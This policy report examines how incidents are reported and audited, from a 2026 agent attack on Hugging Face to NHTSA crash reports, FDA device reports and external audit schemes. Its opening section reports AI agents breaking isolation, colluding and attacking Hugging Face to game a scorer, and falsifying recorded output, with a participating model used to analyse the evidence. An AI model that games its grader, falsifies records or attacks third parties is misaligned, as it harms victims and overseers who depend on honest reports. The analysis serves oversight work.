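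OpenAI asked outsiders to study the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at the company and took no payment. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of some 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

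About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the motive. On 21 July OpenAI had written that the agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI then revealed that its scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The corrected account came 36 days after the first. A regulator that had acted on the July version might have told developers to guard their answer keys,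 which would not have addressed the main motive.

The agents' reasoning suggests they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most joined anyway. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. This is mildly reassuring about their aims, though it would not have helped Hugging Face.

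The investigators describe several weaknesses in their evidence. Agents had falsified some of the recorded output in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the team found were small and obvious tests. The team could not run new experiments on the internal model. It also had far too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

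OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to state whether it had removed anything important without an agreed description, and reported that it had not. But the agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

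The excluded topics include most of what an overseer would need to explain the delay. No independent party has published an examination of why the observation in late May did not reach the people who needed it, or why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of both, which the company published while it was still reviewing its procedures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap, reporting that the instructions allowed only one intended way of solving each task and warned that the agents would fail if they used another.

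A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted voluntary access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, or, failing that, a law requiring such access after severe incidents. METR's proposals would also go further than this investigation did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. It makes sense to do both, starting with the narrower one. GovAI notes that the EU rules under which OpenAI notified the authorities do not require an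 independent investigation.

### Decisions that changed after the disclosures

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day of the alert, and blocked the test altogether on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the internal model's family was shut down, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in late August that the company was still pausing some work and delaying the release of Astra. OpenAI says it was responding partly to Astra's own capabilities, not only to the breach.

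Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened its security and changed its organisation, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in a public database of AI incidents. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic would delay similar training runs and releases until METR finished a planned review of Anthropic's incidents.

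Disclosures also prompted other developers to search their records. Hugging Face's announcement led to contact between it and OpenAI, OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's review, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to examine their own records. This feedback was useful, but it depended on each company acting voluntarily, starting with the victim. If Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion quietly, OpenAI might still have found its agents' activity on 19 July, because its own monitoring raised that alert, but it is less clear that Anthropic would have searched its records that month.

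Government responses took longer. In the week of 24 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's admission, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. In October, after the visa applications became public, the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for laboratories to alert federal officials to incidents.

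OpenAI wrote on 21 July that it was regularly briefing its board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their effects. A week later it said it would go over its findings with the committee once the internal review was complete. Neither statement shows whether the committee had heard about the 5 July compromise before the attack. The answer matters more for judging OpenAI's reporting to its board than the later briefings do, because everyone was already paying attention by then.

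### Incidents that nobody can time

As with Meta's research, a delay can be measured only after an incident becomes public, so measured delays are probably shorter than the real ones.

Recent incidents add to the distortion because some have not yet become public. Suppose that half of all incidents become public after 30 days and the other half after 200, an average of 115 days. A ledger limited to the past six months would include only the quick half and average 30 days. Manifold's figures, counted on 30 October, cover July 2025 to September 2026, so they probably leave out slow disclosures from the last few months. An apparent improvement in late 2026 might disappear as more cases from that period became public.

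Manifold found that the root cause was fully explained in only 24% of the disclosed cases, and the exact model and version were named in only 12%. Manifold sells security and benefits from concern about these gaps, but a regulator would need the same information to tell whether two incidents share a cause.

The number of incidents a company has disclosed also doesn't show how safe it is. Anthropic has three of the six rows in the table partly because it searched its records and published what it found, whereas a developer that doesn't search would have none.

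## What regulators can learn from crash and medical device reports

Two American agencies were collecting incident reports years before any state required them from frontier developers. NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving cars that partly or wholly drive themselves, and the FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices, some of which run on AI. NHTSA has received thousands of reports and the FDA millions, but neither can tell from the reports alone how dangerous a product is.

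### NHTSA's standing order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered car makers and operators to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. A "Level 2" driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. The order applies only to companies NHTSA names, so car owners and dealers have no duty to report.

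Companies at first had one day to report a serious crash (FleetOwner, *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting*, 2021). A later amendment allowed five days for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and allows five days for both.

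| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company receives notice | A death, a person taken to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle | The same, except that a towed vehicle is not enough |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, and some with less | No report |

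Companies have to report a crash only if the driving system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

The deadline starts when the company receives "notice", which NHTSA defines broadly enough to include a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. This makes it harder to postpone a report than under California's rule for frontier developers. But a company doesn't have to search for crashes it hasn't heard of, or gather more details about the ones it knows about.

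The 2025 amendment also ended the requirement to file a monthly report even when there was nothing new. This saves work, but NHTSA can no longer use those empty reports to confirm that a company's reporting system is still running. The amended order lasts three years, until April 2028. In 2025 NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq.

### Why the most reports may not mean the most danger

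By August 2025 Tesla had filed 2,308 of the more than 2,600 reports on Level 2 systems, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. A year later its share was roughly 85% and its total was nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system, which also requires an attentive driver.

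On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, NHTSA publishes the crash data and warns against using the counts to rank companies. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA lacks the exposure data needed to turn the counts into rates.

The counts also depend on how a company learns of crashes. Some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately. The maker of a less connected car may hear of a crash only if the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that the assistance system was on. Several companies may also report the same crash, and NHTSA can't always match the reports.

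An example with invented figures shows how far these problems can distort a ranking.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 400 | 40 |
| Duplicates among them | 20 | 0 |
| Share of its crashes that the maker learns of | 95% | 40% |
| Crashes that actually happened | 400 | 100 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 2 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 1.0 |

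Maker A reported 380 different crashes out of 400 (95%), and Maker B reported 40 out of 100 (40%). Maker A filed ten times as many reports, but its crash rate is one fifth of Maker B's. If NHTSA had the mileage but did not know how many crashes each company missed, it would calculate rates of 0.19 and 0.4. It would rank the two makers correctly but understate Maker B's crash rate by more than half.

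Tesla may resemble Maker A. Lambert, who is critical of the company, accepts that its cars probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's. But even comparing crashes per mile would be unfair, because drivers tend to use these systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than towns, and often take over when the road gets difficult. A fair comparison needs miles driven on the same kind of road in similar conditions.

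Tesla publishes its own safety statistics for Full Self-Driving (FSD). In June 2026 two senators asked NHTSA to examine them (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, 2026). In their letter, the senators complained of "serious statistical problems" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Without its own mileage data, NHTSA can't easily confirm or correct Tesla's figures.

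Outsiders have to estimate the mileage. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a calculation that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The calculation used a mileage figure from Tesla's earnings report, extrapolated by several weeks. Even if the mileage is right, 14 crashes are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for 14 events runs from about 7.7 to 23.5, so the fleet's rate could be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Comparing it with the rate for human drivers is harder still, because robotaxi operators must report minor bumps that most drivers never mention to the police.

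### What the narratives contain

The most informative part of a crash report is usually the narrative, a short account in the company's own words. NHTSA lets companies claim that three items are confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. Lambert calculates that Tesla has withheld 99.9% of its narratives on driver assistance crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

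NHTSA still receives the full text, but the redactions prevent journalists, researchers and legislators from checking whether the regulator has missed something. Lambert has tried to work around them by matching the time, city and car model in the redacted reports with local news of fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described the latest matches in November 2026. A match shows that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but not that it caused the crash.

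Tesla has argued that its crash narratives contain business secrets. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that companies may be redacting more than such secrets, according to Torque News.

In 2026 Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claim for its robotaxi crash reports and released all 17 narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, although a few were worrying. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two. Anyone who had blamed the software for all 17 was wrong, and Tesla's secrecy had made that mistake more likely. A crash under remote control points engineers to a different fault, perhaps in the video link or the operator's training.

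### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Many of the company's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, although the rules at the time required them within one or five days of learning of a crash. According to NHTSA's opening summary, Tesla filed some of these reports in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

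The first of two letters, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), listed 123 reports, about 5% of those Tesla had filed by then. If Tesla's explanation is right, the case shows a weakness in the usual advice to rely on automatic data. A car that transmits crash data gives better information than a customer's phone call, but when the transmission or the software that reads it fails, the company can lose reports from hundreds of cars at once. NHTSA asked Tesla how it learns of such failures and which office must fix them.

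NHTSA had also received information that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company did not report to the agency. It first asked Tesla to list every such case. In its second letter, sent on 10 October, NHTSA instead asked how Tesla handles customers' complaints and lawsuits that the company's own data do not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash, described in a newspaper, that killed four people. Neither letter establishes that Tesla broke the order.

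Tesla had to answer the second letter by 21 November 2025, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion since. If NHTSA finds violations, it can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. At the daily rate, 123 reports that were each six months late would come to more than $600 million, so the maximum would limit the penalty.

### Investigations that began with reports

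Crash reports have been more useful as leads than as statistics. NHTSA needed only four to open an investigation in October 2024 into how Tesla's FSD copes with fog, dust and sun glare, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. By then it was examining nine crashes, and a recall could affect 3.2 million vehicles, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told NHTSA that newer software would have prevented three of the nine.

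The engineering analysis began 17 months after the investigation opened. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that in August the agency was still waiting for some of Tesla's answers in what appears to be the same engineering analysis. Some delay is unavoidable, because investigators have to reconstruct each crash and test the cars. But five-day reports do little to protect drivers if the next steps take years.

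A second investigation covers traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as running red lights. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each case starting 30 seconds before the violation, the software version, and whether the driver had received a warning. Tesla struggled to supply so much data and obtained a second extension. Many violations cause no crash, so they never trigger a report under the standing order.

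Reports can also lead to repairs. In 2024 NHTSA investigated Waymo after 22 incidents, some of which the agency had learned about from crash reports. Waymo later recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles because the vehicles could hit gates and chains.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software, which had misclassified the collision, then made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

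Cruise's staff met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA the next day. In some meetings they tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but they did not point out the dragging. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that about 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

California's vehicle department said it had at first seen the video only up to the car's first stop, and had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

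In 2024, California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The fines total about $2.1 million, very little for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

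The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. That account is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission, but either way the reporting rule partly worked. NHTSA got a report within a day and knew that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian. But Cruise's narrative left out the one fact that showed a fault in the software. An agency that asked for the raw video as well as the narrative would depend less on the company's choice of words.

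### The FDA's database

The FDA's main record of harm from medical devices is MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Three groups must report to the system:

- Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent serious harm.
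- Importers have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries.
- Hospitals, nursing homes and similar institutions have ten working days. They report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer.

Doctors, patients and relatives may report voluntarily. Manufacturers of some devices can summarise malfunctions every quarter instead of reporting each one. The FDA has been combining its databases of harm from drugs, vaccines and devices into one system, which should make them easier to search but won't add facts missing from the reports.

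Many medical device problems never reach the FDA. In 1986 the US government's audit office estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their device problems to the agency. Congress made some hospital reporting compulsory in 1990, so the estimate is out of date. But a nurse still has to suspect the device, find the time and fill in a form.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of late reports, and it covers devices of every kind. It examines the first report of each event that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022, and compares the date the manufacturer learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. The study includes more than 4.4 million reports, covering 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions (HealthDay, 2025).

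About 71% of the reports arrived within 30 days, another 4.5% arrived within six months, and 9.1% took longer, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) and the study itself. The remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether the manufacturer met the deadline for those. Only about 14%, or 600,000 reports, were demonstrably late, although some news coverage said that nearly a third were. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes the result more accurately.

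Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. The FDA could therefore remove much of the delay by dealing with three companies, and the average is a poor guide to a typical manufacturer. The devices with many late reports included hospital infusion pumps and glucose monitors, according to HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*.

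The study measured only the time after a manufacturer learned of an event, so it could not count the weeks before a patient complained or the events that nobody reported.

### Finding AI in the reports

MAUDE has no reliable way to pick out problems caused by AI. Researchers usually start from the FDA's list of authorised devices that use AI, find the reports about those devices, and read them.

Jessica Handley and colleagues at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, reviewed 429 reports for a paper published in 2024. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%) and did not have enough information to decide on another 148 (34%). The true share of events in which AI may have played a part could therefore be anything from 25% to 60%, depending on how many of the undecided cases involved it. A regulator would need a much narrower range to know whether the problem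 was growing.

Boris Babic and colleagues linked 823 authorised AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 90% of the reports concerned two products, an ultrasound catheter for the heart and a blood glucose monitor. That leaves fewer than 95 reports for the other 821 devices, so most of them had none. These devices may have been almost faultless, but the lack of reports is poor evidence of that because the reporting channel is weak. A report about a catheter may also describe a broken part unrelated to its software.

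Reuters later searched a longer list of devices and found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). Only about 115 cited problems with software or algorithms, according to an aggregator's summary, Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The remaining reports are not evidence against AI, though it may have played a part in some of them.

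### The TruDi navigation system

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* focused on TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in its first three years on the market. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries. Tom's Hardware lists leaks of the fluid around the brain among the problems.

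The two periods differ in length, so the reports are better compared per year. Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 reports in a little over four years is about 23 a year. This ninefold rise does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous, because the figures leave out the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, an unchanged risk per operation would produce the same rise. Lawsuits and press coverage can also encourage people to report events they would once have ignored.

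Integra LifeSciences, which bought the TruDi system in 2024, told Reuters that medical device reports about it "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use", according to Gizmodo. The FDA also warns that such reports often lack detail and cannot be used to assign blame. Patients who are suing allege that Acclarent lowered its safety standards and aimed for only 80% accuracy to launch the AI sooner. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

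The company's argument is correct, but it applies to nearly every report in MAUDE. If regulators accepted it as a reason to do nothing, the database would have no purpose. A ninefold rise is a good reason to obtain the number of operations and, for each case, the software version and the recorded position of the instrument, and to compare that position with the patient's scan. Acclarent, Integra and the hospitals probably have much of this information.

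### Errors that are not malfunctions

FDA rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. This definition suits an infusion pump that stops, but it is less suitable for software that makes predictions, since its specification allows some wrong answers.

Suppose a manufacturer specifies that its software finds 90% of tumours of a certain kind. In 1,000 patients with such tumours, it misses 100 and still works as intended. Then hospitals buy new scanners that produce slightly different images, and the software finds only 80%, a decline engineers call drift. It now misses 200 tumours, but each missed tumour looks like those it missed before, so a doctor who sees one has no reason to think anything has changed.

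A hospital with 50 such patients a year would expect five misses before the drift and ten after it. If it counted misses at all, it could easily attribute the increase to chance. Across 40 such hospitals, the expected total would rise from 200 to 400, which chance could not plausibly explain, but nobody adds up the figures.

Bias is hard to see for the same reason. If the software finds 92% of tumours in men and 78% in women, each report still describes one patient and one missed tumour. The FDA's form has boxes for the patient's sex, age and race, so an analyst could count reports by group. But to calculate the two rates, the analyst would also need to know how many tumours the software found in each group, and nobody reports correct results.

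Some wrong outputs do reach MAUDE. A June 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, labelled structures as the wrong body parts. Someone noticed because the mistake was obvious on the screen. When software misses a tumour, the screen shows no obvious mistake, and a doctor who also missed the tumour may blame themselves rather than the software.

### What makes a report usable

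The table compares what NHTSA and the FDA get with each report.

| Information | NHTSA's standing order | MAUDE |
|---|---|---|
| How much people use the product | Not collected | Not collected |
| Software version | Collected, but the company may claim confidentiality | No box of its own on the standard form |
| Date of the event | Collected, and published as month and year | Often incomplete |
| Account of what happened | The company may claim confidentiality | Published, but often short on detail |
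| Power to demand more | Written questions, with daily fines for not answering | Further questions, and follow-up studies for some devices |

Exposure data, such as miles driven, would help regulators most, but only if companies report it for each software version. Suppose a car maker reports 30 crashes over 300 million miles on its old software and 10 crashes over 50 million miles on its new software. The number of crashes fell, but the crash rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per million miles. NHTSA would need both the mileage and the software version to check Tesla's claim that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes in poor visibility.

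Companies object to wider reporting mainly because of the burden. When NHTSA eased its rules in 2025, its chief counsel said that developers would "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Some of the changes were sensible, since duplicate reports of the same crash from two companies make the data worse. But the objection is weak for mileage, because a company whose cars transmit data already has the figures and could send one table a quarter. Mileage reporting would be harder for makers of less connected cars, but they could send an estimate based on a sample of vehicles.

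Confidentiality is a better objection, because detailed mileage could show competitors where a company plans to expand. NHTSA could collect the miles for each city and publish only national rates. Publishing mileage also has a precedent in California, which has for years reported how far each company's autonomous test cars drive in the state. Similarly, a company could black out a technical detail in a narrative without hiding the whole account. NHTSA already tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, but its lawyers have to enforce this in each report.

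FDA rules ease companies' fear of lawsuits by stating that a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. A company can therefore report early and argue about the cause later.

Standard fields let regulators search for patterns without reading every narrative, but someone still has to read the important ones. The 4.4 million reports in the study by Everhart and colleagues amount to about 5,300 every working day. Twenty-two people could spend two minutes on each report, which is not enough time to understand an operation. To spend half an hour on each, the FDA would need about 330 people who did nothing else.

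Both NHTSA and the FDA have been losing staff. Land Line reports that NHTSA announced it was laying off 4% of its employees early in 2025, though it said its Tesla investigations would not suffer. In the FDA division that assesses imaging devices and software, 15 of 40 AI scientists had left or been laid off, according to Tom's Hardware. Those scientists would have been the most likely to recognise drift in a set of odd reports.

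BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial in which researchers call for active surveillance, where an agency looks for harm in the records of ordinary medical care instead of waiting for reports. Those records include patients for whom a device worked as well as those for whom it failed, so an agency could calculate rates of harm and compare men with women or one year with the next. Hospitals would first have to record which version of the software they used for each patient.

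## External audits and who controls them

NHTSA and the FDA learn mainly what companies measure and write down. An external audit should give an overseer a second source of information, in which an outsider examines records that the public can't see and compares them with the company's claims. This second source is useful only if it is independent of the first.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verifying a claim from evaluating a practice. An auditor who confirms that a developer ran a certain test is verifying, while an auditor who judges whether the test was good enough is evaluating. An audit can do either or both, and its value depends on five things:

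- who appoints and pays the auditor
- what the auditor may examine
- which evidence the auditor tests, and what the auditor accepts on management's word
- who receives the findings
- what the company must do about them

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. The resulting order, final in August 2012, required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, though the Commission had to approve the choice. Facebook had to send the Commission the first report but could keep later ones until officials asked for them.

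Facebook's management listed the company's privacy controls and asserted that they worked. PwC tested the controls on the list and gave an opinion on the assertion. PwC's report covering the two years to February 2017 concluded that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

Ten months into those two years, Facebook learned that the researcher behind a quiz app had passed data to Cambridge Analytica. The app had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never installed it. The public version of PwC's report does not mention the incident. It is unclear whether Facebook kept the matter from PwC or PwC considered it outside the assessment. The Commission later alleged that Facebook gave developers data without screening them, generally requiring only that they accept its terms. An assessor could therefore confirm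 that every developer had accepted the terms even while one was passing data on.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order from the Federal Trade Commission. The new assessor must gather its own evidence and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. It reports every quarter to a committee of the board, and the Commission can remove it. In 2023 the Commission said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses that posed substantial risks to the public. Meta (formerly Facebook) disputed the Commission's case against it. The new assessor had more freedom than the earlier one and found more problems, but Facebook's privacy programme had also changed since 2017, so this is not a controlled comparison.

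### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers screen or score job applicants. An employer must hire an independent auditor each year and post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer keep using a tool with a low one.

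For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A tool counts only if it weighs more than any other factor or can overrule human judgement, so two employers using the same software can reach different conclusions. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and may not represent other employers.

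Auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider withholding an audit safer than publishing figures that a rejected applicant could use in court. Meta had a similar reason to avoid research on harm.

Published audits can also be poor evidence. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits by 11 auditors. Some used randomly generated scores, which don't show how the tool treats real applicants. Others pooled data from several employers without showing how much came from the employer that posted the audit. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown.

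Missing data can change a result substantially. Suppose a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.9, but it also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 / 120 and the ratio 0.75. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check this way would be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

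Auditors also had trouble getting data. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that vendors often controlled the information while the law placed its duties on employers. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors to work out how to get access and interpret the evidence.

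The city's own checks were also weak. The state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

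If all 17 problems were real, the city's review caught about 6% of them. In the earlier silence calculation, a clean result from such a check would lower a 10% estimate of a hazard only to 9.5%. The comptroller's staff did better with the same documents. They had no client to please, and they took the trouble to check. The city has agreed to most of their recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

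### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives auditors of very large platforms a stronger position. The platform pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and a firm that has sold the platform related services in the previous year can't audit it. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor can demand data, visit premises and question staff. If the opinion is not wholly positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't.

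The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. They included negative conclusions on individual duties, so auditors were willing to criticise the platforms that had hired them. But some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. This was defensible, since a private firm may not want to prejudge an official case, but it left gaps on the duties the regulator had most doubts about.

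Auditors can check precise duties more easily than vague ones. For example, they can check whether a platform explains its decisions to remove posts. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks and does not specify how much harm to teenagers is acceptable. Auditors may start from benchmarks the platform uses to judge itself, so a positive opinion can mean that the platform met its own standard. Outside research on a platform's data can measure the harm directly, so it complements these audits.

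### Illinois, California and the White House Accord

No American state required safety audits of frontier developers until Illinois passed its law in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor examines compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and redacted report must be public within 30 days.

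The table compares the four schemes.

| | Facebook's 2012 order | New York City | Digital Services Act | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | Facebook, with official approval | The employer | The platform | The developer |
| What the auditor examines | Privacy controls that management listed | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with the Act | Compliance with the law, and internal controls |
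| Who receives the findings | The Federal Trade Commission, on request after the first report | The public, on the employer's website | The European Commission and the public | The emergency agency, the attorney general and the public |
| What follows a bad result | No automatic step | No duty to change the tool | A written response within a month | Possible fines if the developer broke the law |

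Illinois's auditors could answer some questions that outsiders can't. Public documents did not identify anyone responsible for pausing a model or reporting an incident, but an auditor of internal controls could ask who is responsible and request proof that the person has done the job. However, developers write the safety frameworks that auditors will judge them against, and the vague wording that protects directors in court would also make breaches hard for auditors to find.

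Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent duty. California's legislators included audits in an earlier version of SB 53 but then removed them. Another California measure, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator notice an auditor who attracts repeated complaints, but enrolment doesn't prove competence. *Trust but Verify* also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

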